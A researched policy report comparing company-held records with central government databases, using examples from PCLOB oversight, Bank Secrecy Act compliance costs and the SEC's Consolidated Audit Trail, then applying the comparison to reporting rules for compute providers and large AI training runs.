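If an agency searches its own database, someone outside the agency needs the power to inspect the searches. For counterterrorism programmes, Congress gave that job to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which had found little value in the NSA's phone records programme. In January 2025 President Trump fired three of the board's four sitting members. The board needs three of its five seats filled to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), so the remaining member, Republican Beth Williams, could not do so alone.

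Two of the fired members sued, and in May 2025 a judge ruled their removal unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

The board's staff still publish reports, so some outside scrutiny continues. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 staff report that largely supports Section 702, a law under which the government collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Another staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour. But Williams is the only member named in the board's 2026 announcements, and she has publicly urged Congress to renew Section 702. A full board could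 have published a dissent, as it did over the phone records.

President Trump also fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The Treasury's inspector general still published a critical audit of FinCEN a year later, so oversight by inspectors general has not disappeared, but it depends on officials the president can try to remove.

### Is one log easier to audit than many?

Supporters of central databases reply that an inspector can audit one well-kept log much more easily than the files of hundreds of companies. The 2007 review of the FBI's national security letters supports their argument. Inspectors had to read case files at field offices, when a central log could have shown them every request at once. Software could also flag suspicious searches, such as those for a user's own relatives or those without a case number.

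Someone still has to read the log. If an inspector needs five minutes to check whether a search had a proper reason, checking a random 1% of the searches in FinCEN's own tool would take 2,100 hours a year, about one person's full-time work. If an official made 20 improper searches in that year, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. That might be enough to deter some people, especially if software also flagged the oddest searches.

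But checking 1% of the searches in other agencies' systems would take about 25 more people, and they would need access to each agency's logs. Some of those searches are probably automated and would be quicker to check. Still, the argument for a single log is weak if agencies can take copies of the database, so a government that wants the benefit of one log has to make everyone search the same system.

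Even a perfect log mainly helps catch officials who break the rules. If an administration changes the rules, the searches it orders will look proper in the log, and the inspectors work for the same government. Keeping records with companies is a weak protection against one detective with a plausible subpoena, but it works better against a policy that affects a million people. If no agency had held the 1.28 million addresses that ICE wanted, ICE would have had to ask many companies for them, and any of them could have gone to court before sending anything.

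## Who pays, and how much?

Both arrangements involve the costs of building a store for the records, keeping them, answering officials' requests and correcting errors. When companies hold the records, they pay most of these costs. A central database moves some of the costs to the government, but companies usually keep their own copies and must also pay to send the records in.

| Cost | Company-held records | Central database |
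|---|---|---|
| Building the store | Each firm adapts its own systems | The government, or the firms through fees; firms also build reporting systems |
| Keeping the records | Firms | The government or fee-payers, plus firms for their own copies |
| Answering requests | Firms search, and agencies sometimes reimburse them | Agencies run their own searches |
| Correcting errors | Firms fix their files, and agencies repair any work based on them | Firms correct and resend reports, and the government removes bad records |

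Errors often cost someone other than those who made them. Faults in carriers' billing files, for example, led the NSA to delete three years of records from a phone programme that cost more than $100 million.

### What eleven banks spent

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) calculates what 11 banks and credit unions spent in 2018 to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million and covered staff, software and outside contractors, but not office space or fines. GAO picked institutions of different sizes and types, so the sample can't give a reliable national average.

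Keeping records was fairly cheap where it was automated. The rule on recording wire transfers took about 5% of compliance spending on average, but 13% and 16% at two community banks that checked thousands of transfers by hand. Answering section 314(a) requests took about 1% or less at 10 of the 11 institutions. At the other, a tiny credit union, staff looked up every name themselves, which took about eight hours for each of that year's 28 lists.

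If each of the nearly 14,000 institutions in the system spends an hour on each fortnightly list, together they spend about 360,000 hours a year, or more than 50 hours for every name the government sends. The true total may be lower, because most of the banks in GAO's sample needed an hour or less.

Banks spend much more on deciding what is suspicious than on reporting it. Monitoring and investigation made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reports, while writing and filing them made up 7%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Currency transaction reports, which need little judgement, cost about $7 each on average.

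| Institution | Suspicious activity reports | Cost of each | Currency transaction reports | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large bank A | 3,712 | $1,325 | 64,035 | $4 |
| Very large bank B | 6,757 | $499 | 72,583 | $8 |
| Large credit union A | 49 | $1,169 | 17,691 | $3 |
| Small community bank B | 2 | $17,773 | 23 | $5 |

At $7 each, the 21.5 million currency transaction reports that FinCEN received in fiscal 2025 would have cost firms about $150 million. At the two very large banks' costs per report, the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports would have cost between $2.4 billion and $6.4 billion. These figures are very rough because they are based on a few banks' costs in 2018, but the gap between the two kinds of report is too wide to be due to which banks were sampled. What triggers a report seems to affect the cost more than where the records are stored. If banks sent every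 transfer to a central database, they would save little unless the government also took over spotting suspicious ones.

### Why small firms pay more

Compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions in GAO's sample and about 0.6% at the three largest. Every bank needs a full compliance programme, however few customers it has. If a bank with 1,000 customers pays $10,000 for the independent test of its controls, it spends $10 per customer. A bank with a million customers could pay $500,000 for a far more thorough test and spend only 50 cents per customer.

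Costs that rise with the number of customers don't have this effect. When banks had to start identifying the owners of business customers, one small credit union opened a single such account in 2018 and spent less than $100 preparing for the rule. The largest bank opened more than 36,000 and spent about $3.7 million, or roughly $100 per account. Rules are therefore hardest on small firms, which would include small compute providers, when they require a system that costs about the same whatever the firm's size.

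The rule also burdens customers. The banks told GAO that they generally didn't charge customers directly for compliance, but they limited some higher-risk products and services to save money. Compliance budgets don't include the burden on people who can't open an account as a result.

### Why industry totals are so much larger

In 2024 LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and data, put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. The company has an interest in a high estimate, because it makes its software look inexpensive by comparison. The total also covers work beyond Bank Secrecy Act compliance, such as checking customers against sanctions lists, which GAO left out of its estimate.

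Even an honest estimate depends heavily on what it counts. GAO put one bank's direct costs at about $15 million, more than the $13 million budget of the bank's compliance department. GAO had included time that cashiers and branch managers spent on compliance, while the department's budget included office space and travel. A survey that asks managers for a single total can easily mix these definitions, and scaling the answers up to a whole industry magnifies the errors. Such totals also tend to include work that banks would do without a legal requirement, such as identifying the people who borrow from them.

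### FinCEN's budget and the company register

Congress gave FinCEN about $190 million for fiscal 2024. That pays for enforcement and analysis as well as the database of bank reports, so the government spends far less on receiving the reports than firms spend on producing them.

The imbalance was even greater for the register of company owners. FinCEN estimated that companies' first-year costs would be $21.7 billion, more than 100 times its own annual budget. The average was roughly $680 for each of about 32 million companies. But FinCEN expected most companies to have simple ownership and to spend only about $85, while those with the most complicated ownership would spend about $2,600. Much of the total was the estimated value of owners' and advisers' time. Later years would have cost much less because companies would only have had to report changes.

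The estimate supports the Treasury's complaint about the burden, though it is a forecast and not a record of what companies spent. A central database can look cheap to the agency that wants it because almost none of the $21.7 billion would have appeared in the federal budget.

### Share trading before the central database

For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, got trading records by sending brokers questionnaires, known as "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper. Brokers began to answer electronically in the late 1980s, but the system still covered only completed trades.

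The blue sheets don't show cancelled orders, which traders can use to manipulate prices. In a scheme called spoofing, a trader places large orders to buy a share, waits for other people to push up the price, sells his own shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. The blue sheets would show only the sale. Exchanges had their own records of orders, but these often didn't identify the customer. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), regulators might not be able to tell that two sets of orders came from the same person.

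On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account. The SEC proposed a central database on 26 May, according to its project timeline, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges didn't report that the system was fully in place until July 2024.

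The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, receives a record each time someone places, routes, changes, cancels or completes an order for US shares or options. Software links these records so a regulator can follow an order across brokers and exchanges. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, run the database under SEC rules.

### Cheaper records and a bigger bill

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

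Trading volume explains much of the increase. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion in 2024. Options quotes grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The forecast works out to about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. The CAT cost less than half as much per record as the SEC had expected, but more than four times as much in total. The operator of a database that must accept every record can't control its costs when traders' computers can create more records almost for free.

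The exchanges and the SEC have since cut spending by relaxing some of the requirements. The SEC said these changes had cut the 2025 budget by up to $94.1 million, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026). The first budget for 2026 was about $156 million. Storage and processing are still expensive. The exchanges run the database through a company, CAT LLC, whose *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) allows $58.8 million for cloud hosting in the first nine months of the year. The SEC once expected the whole system to cost less than that for a full year.

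None of these figures includes what brokers spend preparing their reports. When the SEC approved the plan, it expected the CAT to cost the industry a total of about $1.7 billion a year, with the database itself making up about 3% of that. Brokers still have to maintain the blue-sheet system, although FINRA was able to close one of its older databases in 2021.

### The fight over the bill

The exchanges govern the CAT, but brokers pay much of its cost. A funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the plan. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit threw it out, mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass on their costs, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court put its decision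 on hold so the SEC could do an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

By December the hold had ended without a new plan. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) therefore assumed no income for the coming year. The company's $119 million reserve would have run out by the end of September.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year plan under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee for each trade. Under the revised budget, brokers will pay about $10.1 million in 2026, and the exchanges and FINRA about $5 million. These fees are small because the reserve covers most of the year's costs. The American Securities Association went back to court within days of the approval.

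The dispute shows the danger of letting one party make spending decisions that another pays for. An exchange that can pass its share of the cost on to brokers has less reason to reject an expensive feature, and the brokers can't reject it. Company-held records can create a similar problem, because an agency that pays nothing for a search has little reason to narrow its request. The Right to Financial Privacy Act reduces this problem by requiring federal agencies to reimburse banks for many of the searches they request.

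On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report much the same data. The change would save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). If the SEC is measuring that saving against the 2026 budget, the cost would fall to about what the agency forecast ten years earlier. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

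Brokers have wanted the SEC to take over the CAT for years. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main securities industry association, blames the current structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. With public funding, the SEC would have to justify the CAT's cost to Congress along with the rest of its budget. But investors may still pay, since Congress normally recovers the SEC's budget through a small charge on share sales.

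### A database without names

The original plan would have put customers' personal details in the CAT. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. An amendment in January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details they had already collected.

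The CAT still gives each customer a code, so a regulator can see that one person placed orders through three brokers. The trading records are in a central database, but the names stay with companies, so the regulator has to make a separate request to a broker to learn who the person is. Keeping the names out of the CAT makes it much harder for a thief who breaks in to connect trades with people, but regulators must wait for an answer and brokers must keep a second system running.

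### What a useful record costs

Cost per record is easy to calculate but not very informative. A CAT record costs a tiny fraction of a cent to store because a computer creates it, while bank staff spend about 19 minutes on a currency transaction report. Cost per useful result would be a better guide, but someone would have to record which results were useful.

If each currency transaction report costs firms $7 and law enforcement agencies open 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, firms spend about $130 for every report opened there. The cost per report read in any system is lower, because agencies also read reports in their own systems. But reading a report doesn't mean that it helped, so the cost per report that made a difference to a case must be higher than the cost per report read, perhaps much higher.

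There isn't enough data to calculate a cost per result for suspicious activity reports. The Treasury and some law enforcement agencies have measured outcomes such as how many reports led to investigations, but GAO found that they did not consistently share this data. The phone programme, which cost nearly $7 million per intelligence report, is a rare case where both the total cost and the number of results are known.

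The fair test of the CAT would be how many cases regulators brought that they could not have brought with blue sheets and the exchanges' own records. In April 2026, almost two years after the CAT was complete, the SEC was still asking for public comments to help it judge whether the database was worth its cost.

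## What would each arrangement look like for compute data?

Compute providers already hold much of what a government would want to know about large AI training runs, because they need it to bill customers and run their data centres. Some proposals would only require providers to check their customers and keep the results on file. Others would require them to report every large customer's use to the government twice a year.

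### What providers can and cannot see

A provider knows who pays for each account, how many chips the customer rents, for how long and in which data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that providers also collect data on how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data moves across the network. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate for them. The provider therefore tends to know about a very large job before it starts.

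It is harder for the provider to tell what the job is for. Training a new model and running a finished one for millions of users can both keep thousands of chips busy. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The software would also mistakenly flag some honest customers' jobs. If 100 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 45 other jobs.

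*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider needs access to a customer's code and data to check details such as what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make such access technically impossible. A provider also can't see what its customer does with another provider, or with chips the customer owns.

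### How to calculate the size of a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula a provider would use:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

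The provider knows exactly how many chip-hours it sold, here 7.2 million. It may not be able to measure utilisation, in which case Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a standard assumption. Those chip-hours amount to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the assumption can determine whether a customer is counted as crossing the threshold.

A customer's total can also include computation beyond its model's training run. Developers run experiments before and during training, and Egan and Heim estimate that all this work can take two to four times as much computation as the training itself. A customer that used 10²⁵ FLOP might have trained a model with only a quarter of that.

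### One run, three providers

Now suppose the customer wants to avoid attention, so it splits the training run among three providers, much as bank customers split up cash deposits. It trains for ten days with the first provider, copies the unfinished model to the second for the next ten days, and finishes with the third. Each provider sees about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold, but the customer would not reach the first warning at any of the three.

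To split a run this way, the customer needs three large clusters at the right times, and each move risks delay. But it avoids the harder technical problem of training on chips in several data centres at once, which requires very fast connections between them.

| Arrangement | What officials would learn about the split run | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Providers keep records and report customers above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing, unless they ask | A reason to suspect the customer |
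| Officials send a name to every provider | All three parts | Every name the customer used |
| Officials ask every provider for customers above 10²⁴ FLOP | All three parts, among many other customers' records | A way to link the customer's accounts |
| Central database of customers above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | A lower threshold |
| Central database of customers above 10²⁴ FLOP | All three parts, routinely | A way to link the customer's accounts |

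A central database with the wrong threshold would miss the run just as the providers do. Officials can expose it by adding up its three parts, using either a database or a query to every provider. A query by name has the same weaknesses as a section 314(a) request. Officials can query by amount without naming a suspect, but if they did so every month, they would in effect be building a central database.

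The lower threshold makes splitting much harder, because the customer would need at least 11 providers to keep each part below 10²⁴ FLOP. It also covers many more businesses. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer in the example would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after spending about $1.4 million.

Neither arrangement works well if a customer rents compute through three companies with different names. Officials would have to know that the same people own all three, and the United States has given up most of the ownership register that might have shown this. They would have to rely on each provider having asked its customers who owns them.

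### Proposals that leave the records with providers

Egan and Heim propose that before a customer used more than a set amount of computation, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and find out in general terms what the customer wanted the chips for. A customer that reached the threshold without passing these checks would lose access. The provider would keep records of the large requests it granted or refused, and would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile.

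Some of the suggested signs of high risk are easy to check, such as whether a customer is on the Entity List, BIS's published list of restricted foreign companies. Others take judgement, such as unclear funding or a director's links to a research institution in a country of concern. A provider that feared a fine might report many innocent customers on such grounds, as banks do.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to 12 months. On that trend, the largest runs would be eight to 64 times as big three years later, and an unchanged threshold would cover far more customers than they intended. They therefore wanted regular reviews, which the $10,000 threshold for cash reports never had.

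Heim and colleagues describe record-keeping as one of four jobs for providers, alongside securing their systems, verifying what customers tell them and cutting off those who break the rules. They treat reporting to the government separately. Records that stay with a provider could still help investigators identify who was responsible for an incident, or show whether a developer had told a regulator the truth about a model's size.

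The United States came close to adopting part of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models, and the Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But an order he signed in 2021 had told the department to require providers to verify and record who opens an account, so customer checks have had support from both parties.

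The Cloud Security Act, introduced in the House in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that wants to report a customer but worries about breaking the Stored Communications Act. It would not make providers look for misuse, and it would catch the split run only if one of the three providers noticed something odd.

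Export rules already use company-held records for the chips themselves. Exporters must keep documents such as contracts and invoices for five years and produce them if BIS asks. These records show who bought the chips, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the general rules don't require an inventory of where the chips are now. BIS can therefore trace a sale more easily than it can find out who is using the chips two years later.

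### The new rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipments.

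The rule controls the chips instead of the rental service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a firm needs a licence to export or transfer them if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

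BIS defines "significant" with a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000. The limit is 12 million, or 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is fairly strict for a single data centre. But BIS adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked, so a customer could apparently stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected ones.

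The rule gives firms a strong reason to find out who controls their customers. A licence application also gives BIS information about an arrangement before it begins. But the new restriction doesn't apply to a company headquartered in, say, Canada, however much computing power it rents.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over a network, which present law does not explicitly address, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as still in the Senate Banking Committee. The November rule makes the Act less urgent, but a firm challenging the rule may argue that BIS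 lacked the authority to issue it without the Act. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Proposals for regular reports

BIS already receives some regular reports from abroad. Its 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, created a class of approved data centres, which must keep logs of their chips and report to BIS every six months. In return, they can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators accept the reporting duty because of this benefit, whereas the small businesses that had to report to FinCEN's ownership register received no benefit for doing so.

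Avellar and Grunewald propose going further by having providers add up each large customer's computation and send the totals to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records. The reports would be most useful if BIS limited how much computing power foreign providers could sell to particular customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest covering only customers in places with a high risk of misuse who exceed some number of chip-hours. They rate the method moderately effective because a sophisticated customer could still evade it.

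Half-yearly reports would arrive too late to stop the 30-day run. If the run began on 1 January and the reporting period ended on 30 June, BIS would learn of it five months after it finished, even if every provider reported immediately. A provider that keeps its own records could answer a question about the run before it finished.

The government also plans a mandatory survey of data centres' energy use, which would produce a much cruder central record. A data centre that draws ten megawatts, which Egan and Heim consider enough for a large training run, uses 7,200 megawatt-hours in 30 days. Such a figure could help officials find a large site they didn't know about, but it wouldn't identify the site's customers. Ansari also notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

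### How compute differs from banking

Section 314(a) requests have to reach thousands of financial institutions, but far fewer firms can supply 10,000 connected chips. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia among the main American suppliers. Officials could query every large provider in a day, so they have less need for a database to work out whom to ask.

The small number of providers also makes sharing information among them more awkward. Several develop AI models or have close ties to a developer. If Google and Microsoft told each other how many chips their customers were renting, each might learn a rival's plans. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such exchanges, and they want official guidance on what providers may share. Regulators have said, however, that properly designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to break that law.

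Individual compute records are also more valuable than individual financial records. One person's wire transfer is of little interest to most thieves, but a competitor or a foreign government could use a leading developer's chip-hours to work out when its next model is coming and how large it will be. A central database would put this information about every developer in one place. Delayed reports would be less sensitive, since a run that finished months ago may already have led to a public model, but they would be less useful to officials.

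If BIS has a secret list of suspected front companies, it might not have to take over the matching as the TSA did. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, though for sharing between providers. It lets two parties find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. In a simple version, BIS scrambles its list with a secret key, and the provider scrambles the result with its own. They then scramble the provider's customer list in the opposite order. A name on both lists comes out as the same string of characters, and the rest remain unreadable.

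The technique finds only exact matches, so a front company could escape detection by registering under a slightly different name. The provider also couldn't object to an improper search, just as a German bank can't when BaFin searches its files.

BIS is also small for the work it might be given. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap. The money also has to cover all of BIS's work on export controls.

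How much this matters depends on the threshold. If 500 customers each appeared in two reports a year and an official spent two hours on each report, reading them would take 2,000 hours, about one person's full-time job. With 50,000 customers, it would take 100 people. The harder work would be investigating the suspicious cases, and BIS would have to do that wherever the records were kept.

Avellar and Grunewald would have private auditors approved by BIS do some of the checking. No such system exists yet for export controls. It could bring in more staff than BIS can hire, but an auditor chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to overlook problems.

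### Developers that own their chips

Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres, so the compute provider and the customer are the same company. A bank, by contrast, is normally separate from its customer and has something to lose if it hides the customer's crimes. With either company-held records or a central database, the government would depend on these developers' records about themselves. If a developer left a training run out of a half-yearly report, the government would have no separate provider's bill to check the report against.

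Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim would also like such companies to monitor their own use and keep records, but think the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. The 2023 executive order partly avoided the problem by also requiring reports on the largest clusters, which are harder to hide than a single run. Its threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example if fast connections linked them.

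Chip sales records would provide an independent check. If the seller's records show that a developer has 10,000 of the example chips, those chips can't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, even at full speed. A developer that reported a larger run in that time would need to have other chips. The records would be much less useful for detecting a hidden run, because the developer could say that the chips had been idle or serving customers. Electricity bills would help to test the first explanation but not the second.

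Inspectors could visit the data centre, but a visit can mislead them too. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers. Employees would know about a large training run, so they may be the best source on a company that reports on itself.

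### Objections from customers and providers

Privacy is part of what cloud companies sell, and customers may fear that companies required to count chip-hours will later be required to read customers' files. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a think tank's finding that know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, including some on privacy. They also doubt that monitoring the content of customers' work on a large scale would be legal or commercially practical.

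Supporters reply that providers can calculate total computation from bills without opening customers' files. That reply is convincing for chip-hours, which also have little constitutional protection, but less so for the identity checks. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and identification numbers of a customer's owners, the kind of details thieves took from Coinbase. With a high threshold, few people would be affected, and the provider could check some of these details without storing a copy.

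Customers might also move to providers in countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments, and they consider international agreement essential. The November rule reduces the incentive to move because it applies to controlled chips worldwide. But it doesn't cover data centres that use only Chinese chips, and a strict enough American rule would make those more attractive.

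Egan and Heim expect the cost to providers to be low, since the firms are large and already measure chip-hours for billing. They are probably right about the cost of reporting total chip-hours, but banks' experience suggests that judging which customers are suspicious would cost much more, especially for small providers.

Some critics doubt that the size of a training run is worth recording at all. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a developer can make up for less training by letting a model do more computation each time someone uses it. A capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most dangerous projects, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional computing power.

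Chip-hour records partly address Ansari's point, because they include the time customers spend running models as well as training them. But they can't show whether 10,000 chips are helping a biologist design a vaccine or a weapon. To find that out, investigators would have to look at the customer's work, and they would normally need a warrant for that under either arrangement.
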